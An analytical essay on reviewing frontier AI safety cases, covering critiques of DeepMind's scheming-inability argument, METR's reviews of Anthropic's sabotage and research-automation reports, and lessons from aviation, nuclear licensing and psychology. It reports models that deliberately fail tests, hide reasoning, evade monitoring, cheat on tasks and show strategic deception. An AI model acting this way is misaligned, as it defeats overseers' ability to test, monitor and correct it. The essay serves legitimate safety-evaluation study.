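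Deliberate failure would be a particular problem for this safety case. A model needs some situational awareness to realise that it is being tested, so the ability that DeepMind hoped to rule out could help the model hide that ability. DeepMind had acknowledged this problem. The reviewers criticise DeepMind for not proving that the model was not holding back, but proof is a very high standard. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write on behalf of DeepMind's alignment team that building alignment evaluations robust to deceptive models seems very intractable. If so, the reviewers have found a real flaw that DeepMind may be unable to fix by testing a model's behaviour.

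### The counter-cases

The reviewers gathered their strongest objections into three counter-cases, without trying to show that the model would cause severe harm.

The first criticism concerns the tests and consists of six objections, including the possibility of deliberate failure and the near-duplicate tests. Any one of them is supposed to be enough if it is strong enough. DeepMind's argument needs both of its premises to hold, although showing either inability is enough to establish the second. One objection is that systems capable of severe harm typically have to achieve failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the calculation used for the 50-test case, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

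In the second counter-case, the reviewers object to the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind never specifies who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly, and AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can check. The reviewers also cite DeepMind's own test of sabotaging decisions, in which models swayed people's choices between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. A developer can't easily dismiss an objection based on data it has already accepted.

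The third counter-case is that testing a finished model cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the company, such as how it controls updates and whether anyone can veto a release. Engineers in older industries would probably agree. But this objection applies to almost any safety case that relies on testing a model, and a reviewer could raise it after reading only the summary. Although it supports a negative verdict, DeepMind can learn very little from it about what is wrong with this particular argument.

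The reviewers made mistakes of their own. When weighing the evidence, they found that two of the five stealth tests provided little evidence about stealth either way, but their first counter-case treats the same two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In another appendix, they write that DeepMind requires top human-level situational awareness, when it requires only the basic kind. Neither mistake undermines their main findings, but a team of six missed both while looking for this kind of mistake in DeepMind's work.

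### What the first readings had already caught

Barrett and colleagues wrote down their doubts when they first read the safety case, and returned to them at the end of the project. They report that their combined lists already contained many of the concerns they later developed, and that they could already tell the case was incomplete before they started the structured analysis. They then spent about six weeks developing the objections, finding evidence for them and building their own models. They say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

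This is some of the most direct evidence available on how reviewers of an AI safety case divide their effort, but it is limited. The team wrote "many" without giving a number and didn't publish the individual lists. The same people produced the early doubts and the later findings, then judged how far the two matched. They had also studied the method the week before, and it tells reviewers to look for vague claims and missing links between claims and evidence, so some of the "first impressions" may have come from the training. Nobody without that training read the case for comparison.

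The combined lists also don't show what one reviewer would have found alone. How much reviewers spotted at first clearly varied with their experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance. Kuhn, by contrast, found that teachers and parole officers reasoned no better about their own fields, perhaps because she scored the form of an answer, while these reviewers were judging content.

The team also identified four early points that it might have developed further with more time:

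- The safety case is about whether the model is capable of scheming and ignores how likely it is to try.
- It treats the capability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model could have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind calls this an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which makes it partly a control argument, meaning one that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm.

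The second and third reappear in the appendices, where the reviewers describe situational awareness as a matter of degree and question the quality of oversight. The other two are about whether DeepMind chose the right kind of argument. They may have been lost because the reviewers used a structured method to work through DeepMind's diagram claim by claim, and an objection to the whole approach doesn't belong to any single claim. If so, a careful method can help reviewers find flaws within an argument while distracting them from alternatives to it.

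The reviewers suggested repairs for 12 of the 20 defeaters, but they did not write a better safety case, which they had neither the access nor the mandate to do. Several of the repairs narrow the claim. Another lowers the amount of stealth that DeepMind says a model would need to cause severe harm. That would make the first half of DeepMind's argument easier to defend but the second half harder, because DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks even modest stealth. The reviewers suggested no repair for the possibility that the model fails tests on purpose. In the first counter-case, they mention examining the model's internal states and using techniques to draw out hidden abilities, but they do not explain how either would settle whether the model is doing this.

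One review of one safety case also can't show how well these reviewers tell good cases from bad. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. Reviewers who do this should find more flaws, but they might also reject a sound case, and this team had no sound case to review.

### Was it a research exercise?

The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that it may have been only exploratory research. DeepMind's documents support both readings. The company cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a published summary of the model and its tests. But the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, presents the capability levels for misalignment as illustrative and gives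 no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the reviewers do not cite, makes their strict standard easier to defend. The model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company called this approach exploratory, but it was already using the inability argument to set aside a worrying test result.

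DeepMind has since given the argument a formal role. The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed for serious harm. That judgement depends on the tests for stealth and situational awareness, which the reviewers found too narrow.

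Some of the changes match what the reviewers wanted. DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk from models that reach the new level, taking account of high-risk uses inside the company, and may consider how inclined the model is to misbehave. The level also refers to getting round "basic" oversight, a lower bar than top human-level stealth. However, DeepMind requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels, not at this one.

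There is no sign that the review caused these changes. The framework came out ten days before the date on the reviewers' preprint. DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft, but the earlier framework already used the lower bar. DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply. Shah and Farquhar describe the stealth and situational awareness tests and the new framework without mentioning the review. They also describe new tests of whether models attempt sabotage, which are relevant to one of the two early points the reviewers dropped. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios in one set of these tests.

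## Can a reviewer accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it?

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The two judgements are compatible because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In the invented 50-test case, a reviewer who had given the model every tool that users will have and seen it fail thousands of times could agree that it can't do the harmful task and still reject the developer's argument.

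The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case judged the argument without giving their own estimate of the risk. METR judged the argument and gave its own estimate of the risk when it reviewed three of Anthropic's reports, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. It also had more information, because Anthropic gave it unpublished material and answered its questions.

### Three ratings for each claim

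METR picks out the main claims in a report and rates each of them in three ways, which it first set out in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- *Adequacy of information* is about whether Anthropic has explained its evidence clearly, or has left gaps that it could easily fill by sharing more.
- *Analytical rigour* is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is suitably confident in it.
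- *Agreement with the claim* is about whether METR thinks the evidence strongly supports the claim, and here METR also counts evidence from outside the report.

The 50-test case would do well on information if the developer published the full logs and stated plainly that the model had no tools. It would do badly on rigour. Whether the reviewer agreed with its conclusion would depend on what else they knew.

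METR rates both information and rigour as "sufficient", "significant issues" (called "non-critical" in 2025) or "critical". It counts an issue as critical only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It didn't give this rating to any claim in the three reviews.

This definition makes the severity of a flaw depend partly on METR's other knowledge. Suppose two reports contain the same mistake, but METR has its own test results for only one of the models. The mistake could be critical in one report and only significant in the other, although the arguments are equally bad. So even if METR found no critical issues, a reader can't conclude that the argument works.

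### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as practice for more capable models. The report was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) notes that its safety policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, so the model's release did not depend on the review.

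The report covers nine ways sabotage could begin, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic made three general claims against all of them: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support that conclusion.

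METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to have devised an effective way of hiding its motives without writing any of it down. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be too simple to need writing down, and evidence that a model can't hide a complicated plan doesn't rule this out. For example, the model might recognise a test immediately, or training might have taught it never to mention a bad motive.

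This objection also weakens the tests of the model's behaviour, but METR lowered its confidence only slightly, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. METR was already relying partly on its own reasons for accepting the conclusion.

A reviewer can reject one argument for a conclusion and still accept the conclusion on other evidence, as METR did in a smaller disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, citing in part how easily people could trick it into ignoring its rules. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model that is easy to trick may still be very capable. But it accepted that the model was unreliable, because Anthropic also had direct evidence that it made clear errors on long tasks.

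METR found one of the most important problems by asking about something missing from the report. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about how training had affected the chain of thought. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

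An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. The total fell from 23 to 12, but some of the 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original issues. The counts are also a poor measure of how much the argument improved, because METR could drop an issue when Anthropic merely clarified a sentence.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

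Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the pilot report. Samuel Bowman, one of the report's authors, said in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. He said the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, and he summarised METR's review in almost the same way.

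The two teams' findings differ most clearly about pressure on the chain of thought. A LessWrong post, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission that internal miscommunications about this "became clear only in response to questions from METR". So the internal team hadn't brought them to light, despite having full access. Perhaps insiders assumed they knew how training worked, while METR had to ask. One example can't show that outsiders are generally better at finding flaws, and the internal team may have caught mistakes before METR saw a draft.

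METR was not entirely independent of the internal team, because Anthropic sent it a draft of the internal review soon after it started. If both teams raised the same doubt, METR might have got it from that draft.

Anthropic replied to both reviews when it published them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They said the process had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats, and had supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

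In his talk, Bowman said METR agreed "that we've shown risk is very low". That was a fair summary of METR's view of the pilot report, because METR thought the evidence supported the conclusion, but it would not be a fair summary of what METR wrote about Opus 4.6 in May 2026.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage review

METR began reviewing Anthropic's next sabotage report on 11 February 2026 and sent its draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR published a review of each version, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first covers the February version, and the second covers the version of 3 March.

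Between the two, METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had argued its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals but considered mainly reinforcement learning. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages of training. After Anthropic's revisions, METR raised its rating of this claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". The other significant issue was that Anthropic had not specified clearly enough which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, which made its claims hard to test.

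Most of the six remaining significant issues needed more than rewriting. METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to tell that Anthropic's simulated scenarios were artificial, and wanted Anthropic to find out how often the model did so and how this changed its behaviour. METR also wanted Anthropic to make a serious effort to bring out the model's ability to reason without revealing its reasoning, and then measure that ability directly.

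One of the six did concern the wording. Anthropic had stated in its 2025 report that its argument assumed no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The new report omitted this assumption. METR wanted it restored because another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

METR was "uncertain" about a central claim in both versions, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. These positions are consistent because Anthropic also argued that it would be very difficult for the model to carry out ambitious sabotage under monitoring. METR agreed with that claim despite finding significant issues in the reasoning for it. METR added that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without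 a major incident.

However, some of METR's evidence counted against Anthropic. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR suspected there might be similar misbehaviour that nobody had yet detected.

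In one Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

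### The staff survey

The argument that METR reviewed in May 2026 comes from a broader risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. Anthropic was considering whether a model could automate research and development in AI or another field, which could greatly speed up dangerous work. Its argument had four steps:

1. In a survey of 16 staff, nobody believed that better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
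2. Opus 4.6 therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for research in other fields, so the model can't fully automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its tests of autonomy, meaning that it did too well for them to show what it couldn't do. The survey answers changed after Anthropic contacted some of the participants:

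| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a 50% chance within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The most serious problem with the survey was that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Employees would choose it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. Even if all 16 participants had chosen it at the start, their answers would be compatible with a risk far too high to call very low.

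METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue. This seems right, because asking 1,000 employees the same question would leave the same ambiguity. Enlarging the sample would be the same mistake as running more tests without tools in the 50-test case. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

More fine-grained answers would help only if employees could estimate the chance well, and METR doubted that they could. It had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and was sceptical that people accurately report AI's effect on their work in surveys. It was especially sceptical that people who hadn't used a model much could judge how capable it might become with better tools.

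The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title and opening described it as a way to decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's ASL-4 level for AI research, and the table containing the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so an employee who had misunderstood the question and chosen the lowest option would not have had the same chance to correct the mistake. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

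METR made a mistake about this survey in its earlier review. In March, it complained that Anthropic had understated the original disagreement, but accepted that all five people had eventually changed their answers. Anthropic revealed only during the later review that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had considered it clear that this person was answering something else. METR objected to the statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because Anthropic had no direct answer from one of them.

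As in March, METR published two versions of its May review. The original, whose executive summary is on METR's website (METR, 2026), lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue with the information. The updated review drops this issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the description. The rating for adequacy of information therefore improved, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. The correction made the report more accurate but left the argument from the survey as weak as before.

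### Where the rest of the argument fails

Even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but lacked the expertise in areas such as biological weapons to investigate it deeply. It wanted Anthropic to support the claim, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

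METR's objection to the last step is that partial automation could also be dangerous. Suppose people spend 10% of a research project's time choosing its direction and 90% carrying it out. If AI did everything except choose the direction, and worked 20 times as fast as people, the project would take

$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{20} = 0.145$$

of the original time. Research would go nearly seven times as fast without full automation. The numbers are invented, but METR describes this kind of case, in which AI systems do the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people keep control of the overall direction.

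These objections explain the pattern in METR's updated ratings:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

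METR accepted the premise in the top row and the conclusion in the bottom row, but was unsure whether the premise justified the conclusion. A reviewer who gave only an overall verdict on the risk would not have revealed that doubt.

### The argument METR supplied instead

METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. People had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any field of science that could create serious risks. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence.

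METR had in effect supplied an alternative to Anthropic's argument. Bayes' rule shows how little the original argument can matter to a reviewer in this position. Suppose the reviewer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model can't automate research. The survey result is 1.25 times as likely if the model can't as if it can, and the outside evidence is 20 times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds become

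$$4 \times 1.25 \times 20 = 100,$$

which is a probability of about 99%. Without the survey the odds would be 80 to 1, or 98.8%. With the survey alone they would be 5 to 1, or 83%, which is nowhere near enough to call the risk very low.

METR gave no probabilities, but it said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and likely disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. If Anthropic's answers had not been good enough, METR would have classified some of the issues as critical, a worse rating for the same flaws in the same survey.

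METR's alternative has weaknesses too. Evidence from months of public deployment could not have supported the original decision to release Opus 4.6, because it didn't exist yet. The lack of public reports is also less reassuring about work inside companies, because a company that had automated much of its research might not disclose it. METR had seen some of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, but readers of the public review can't check that evidence. METR's published measurements of how long a task the model could complete were for software engineering, so they are weaker evidence about biology.

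The alternative also only partly answers METR's own objection about partial automation, because a model that can't do research on its own may still speed up the people doing it. METR spent a few sentences on its positive case and several pages criticising Anthropic's. That is reasonable in a review, but the argument METR found convincing has therefore received much less scrutiny than the one it rejected.

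Rejecting the argument matters even when both sides agree about the risk. METR pointed out that the report and its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. A record of harmless public use doesn't carry over to a new model, but Anthropic could repeat the survey. If METR had approved the survey because it agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have relied on the same method for a new model and got a wrong answer.

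### The right to veto a review

METR and Anthropic have a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review before METR published it:

| Published | Subject | Time from start to final review | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 10 weeks | Anthropic checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | About 3 weeks | Anthropic could request redactions or veto publication; METR made one minor issue less specific |
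| May 2026 | Research automation by Opus 4.6 | About 7 weeks | Anthropic could request redactions or veto publication; METR redacted nothing |

Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that it was doing the 2026 reviews, so outsiders might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. The May review is good evidence that Anthropic will allow publication of serious criticism of its arguments. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, so the reviews can't show whether Anthropic would allow publication of one that called the risk unacceptable.

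### Later risk reports

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company downgraded its own safety verdict from February. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment because of incidents involving hacking, all of which happened in a part of the system where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity.

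In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. The incidents in the August report fit METR's concern that Anthropic might be missing misbehaviour, though they may have involved a different part of the system. They don't show that METR was wrong to accept the February conclusion, because the August report covers a later period.

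*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, could have requested a review of the August report but had not. The blogger thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

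## When does a reviewer need an analysis of their own?

METR could reject Anthropic's argument and still accept the conclusion because METR had its own evidence. A reviewer who has only the developer's document can judge little beyond whether the argument works.

Reviewers can start with the safety case and test each step, or they can study the system and write their own list of hazards, or even a whole argument, before reading the developer's. They tend to find different mistakes with each approach.

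### Which mistakes each approach finds

Close reading is a good way to expose bad inferences and weak evidence. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case noticed that nine of its eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem. Months of studying Gemini without reading the safety case would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in DeepMind's evidence and not in the model.

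Starting from the system is better for finding omitted hazards. In the invented 50-test case, a reviewer who starts by listing what an intruder would use will write down the missing tools within minutes, while one who starts with the developer's log may only wonder whether 50 tests are enough. Starting from the system is also better when the argument's framing is wrong. DeepMind's reviewers noticed on first reading that its "inability" argument relied on human oversight, but didn't develop the point in their claim-by-claim analysis.

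Aviation accidents suggest that wrong safety requirements do more damage than mistakes in checking a system against them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to the requirements, which can be wrong because somebody misjudged the hazards or the environment. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. One faulty sensor could cause its flight-control software to push the nose down, and Boeing had not dealt with that hazard. A reviewer who confirmed that the software met its specification would have been correct but would not have helped prevent the crashes.

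AI reviewers still need to do the checking. Aircraft makers have spent decades and a great deal of money learning to verify software, so the errors that survive are elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody understands how a learned model works well enough to verify it in the same way. AI developers could therefore fail at both stages. Hazards are also harder for them to find, because a general-purpose model has no single setting in which to look. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit concentrate on a few extreme dangers without explaining the choice.

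### What people miss on an incomplete list

Experiments suggest that reviewers find it difficult to read a safety case first and then work out what it leaves out, although in theory this would give them the benefits of both approaches.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. Some students saw branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". They estimated how often each would be to blame. Other students saw a tree with three of the branches removed, so the share belonging to those branches should have moved to "all other problems". Most of it didn't:

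| Tree that students saw | Share they gave to "all other problems" | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| All branches | 7.8% | – |
| No starting system, ignition or vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| No battery, fuel system or other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The right-hand column is based on answers from students who saw the whole tree. Everyone knows that cars have batteries, yet students who didn't see a battery branch hardly allowed for battery faults. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still assigned the last branch only about half of what belonged there.

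*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment on the same effect, which also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to distinguish three explanations, each of which would call for a different remedy in a safety review. People may not think of causes they aren't shown, in which case reviewers should make their own list before they read the developer's. People may be unsure what each branch covers and count a flat battery under "starting system", in which case clearer definitions would help. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case reminding reviewers that the developer may have overlooked something would help.

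Participants in these experiments were asked to estimate percentages, not to look for missing causes. A safety reviewer whose job is to look for omissions would probably do better than a student who had no reason to suspect any. On the other hand, the experiments used a problem familiar to everyone in the study, a car that wouldn't start, and nobody has encountered most of the hazards that a frontier AI model might pose.

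Numbers in a document can also pull a reader's judgement towards them, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Arizona inspect a real house and estimate its value. The agents all received the same information pack except for the asking price, which the researchers had made up. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. An $18,000 difference in the asking price therefore moved the average valuation by $7,379, or 41% as much. Few agents named the asking price among the things they had relied on.

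It was reasonable for the agents to consider the asking price, since a real one is usually evidence of what a house is worth. A developer's estimate of the risk is evidence too, but a reviewer who has already seen "very unlikely" can't easily tell how much of their own "very unlikely" is independent.

Examples also constrain people who are trying to invent alternatives. In a 1991 study of design fixation, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Students who first saw an example with both were more likely than the others to include the forbidden features in their own designs. A reviewer who reads a flawed safety case and then writes a replacement could carry over the flaw in the same way.

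### Comparing two lists

Reviewers who list hazards before they read the safety case can also use the overlap between their list and the safety case's to roughly estimate how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, throw them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the developer lists 12 hazards, the reviewer independently lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The reviewer has found 8 of the developer's 12, or two-thirds. If the reviewer found two-thirds of all hazards, then there are about

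$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

The two lists together contain 14 hazards, so about one is missing from both. If only 4 hazards had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 18 found and 12 missing. The developer would have much more work to do, even if every argument in the safety case were sound.

A large overlap is less informative than a small one, because some hazards are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 10 obvious hazards that everyone lists and 10 obscure ones that each side has a 20% chance of noticing. Each list will contain 12 hazards on average, with 10.4 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 13.8. The two lists together contain 13.6, so the formula suggests that almost none are missing, when 6.4 of the 20 hazards are on neither list.

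### Setting out to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, wants reviewers to go further and try to show that the system is unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe, and she thinks people who set out to write one will look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) defends the method but agrees that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

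Leveson also worries that regulators may adopt the author's way of thinking as they read the argument. Other engineers disputed this in a 2014 mailing list thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a problem, civil aviation's designated engineering representatives don't suffer from it "in spades". The US regulator authorises these engineers, who are often on a manufacturer's payroll, to approve designs on its behalf. His question was fair because airliners had become extremely safe. The two 737 MAX crashes have since somewhat weakened his objection, but they involved only one aircraft type and don't show that the whole arrangement was biased.

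In the same thread, Squair (2014) wrote that he would trust safety cases more if they always faced "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and even more if somebody turned them into arguments that the system is unsafe. He compared a safety case to a scientific hypothesis, which other people should challenge with their own methods and evidence before anyone accepts it.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea for AI. It recommends that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case" by outside experts, which in effect puts the AI system on trial. The two sides would answer each other several times and also meet in person, much as experts do on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case,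 and suggest that regulators pay for the risk case.

Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases have already failed. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history is a reason not to present risk cases as an established method, as the original proposal might seem to do. But a ministry could sensibly refuse to replace safety cases and still benefit from reading a risk case as well, so the rejection is weak evidence against using the two together, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

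Peter Wilkinson, who helped set up the offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, thinks a strong regulator already provides the opposition. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts what Leveson says about confirmation bias and says this is why both regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He disputes her claim that accident rates were much higher in industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, because she gives no source for it and published North Sea data don't support it. He was defending systems he had helped build, but he is right that the claim needed a source. He also admits that the opposite is hard to prove, since major disasters are rare and safety cases are only one influence on them.

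Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for Britain's safety regulator that found good support for the view that writing safety cases helps companies identify hazards better. In some companies, writing one was the first time anyone had thought about the operation in a structured way. If constructing an argument makes companies notice new hazards, it may well do the same for reviewers. However, the review relied on existing literature and concerned people who knew their own plants.

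The developer's framing can still shape a risk case. If its writers read the safety case first and then collect objections, as DeepMind's reviewers did for their three counter-cases, they may concentrate on hazards the developer has already named. Clymer and colleagues don't say who should write first. Their proposal would guard better against omissions if the outside experts listed hazards before seeing the developer's argument, and used the later exchanges to address its details.

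Reviewers who want to show that a system is unsafe will be biased in the opposite direction from the developer. This bias is tolerable if someone else hears the developer's reply and makes the decision, but it is a bigger problem if the reviewers who write the risk case also decide.

### Regulators who do their own calculations

Some regulators already repeat part of the developer's work. When a company applies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for approval of a reactor, it submits computer simulations of accidents such as a loss of cooling water. The Commission checks selected calculations with its own programs, including one called TRACE. FDA statisticians often reanalyse the patient data from a drug company's trials instead of relying on the company's summary.

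Nuclear licensing also shows why somebody has to look beyond the calculations the company thought to do. NuScale, an American company, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages for approval of a small reactor. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which damps the nuclear reaction. In 2020, late in the review, the Commission's independent advisers identified a danger in the emergency cooling. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the water that condensed from the steam and flowed back to the core might contain too little boron to keep the reactor shut down. NuScale changed the design. A reviewer who knows enough physics to ask where the boron goes can see this problem with far less work than it would take to simulate every accident again.

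Reviewers of AI safety cases would find it harder to copy these examples. The Commission can run its own simulation because physicists agree on how water and neutrons behave, and the FDA can redo the statistics because companies have to hand over the data. Nobody has a program that computes the chance that a model will sabotage its developer. Reviewers can run their own tests of a model, but they have to decide what to test and need enough access to the model to run the tests.

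### The limits of independence

A full analysis takes a lot of time and resources. DeepMind's reviewers spent about four person-months, mainly on criticising a single argument, and ran no tests on the model. To build their own argument, they would have needed test environments, computing power and people who could get the best performance out of Gemini.

Outsiders also know less about the system. METR learned by asking Anthropic that training might have put pressure on a Claude model's written reasoning. It could have tested the model for a long time without finding this out. An independent analysis that lacks such facts may be a worse version of the developer's, and the developer could reasonably ignore it.

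A reviewer's own analysis may also be less independent than it seems. In 1986 Leveson and John Knight published an experiment on an idea then popular in software engineering. The idea was that if several teams write the same program separately, they should make different mistakes, so the other programs can outvote whichever one goes wrong. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

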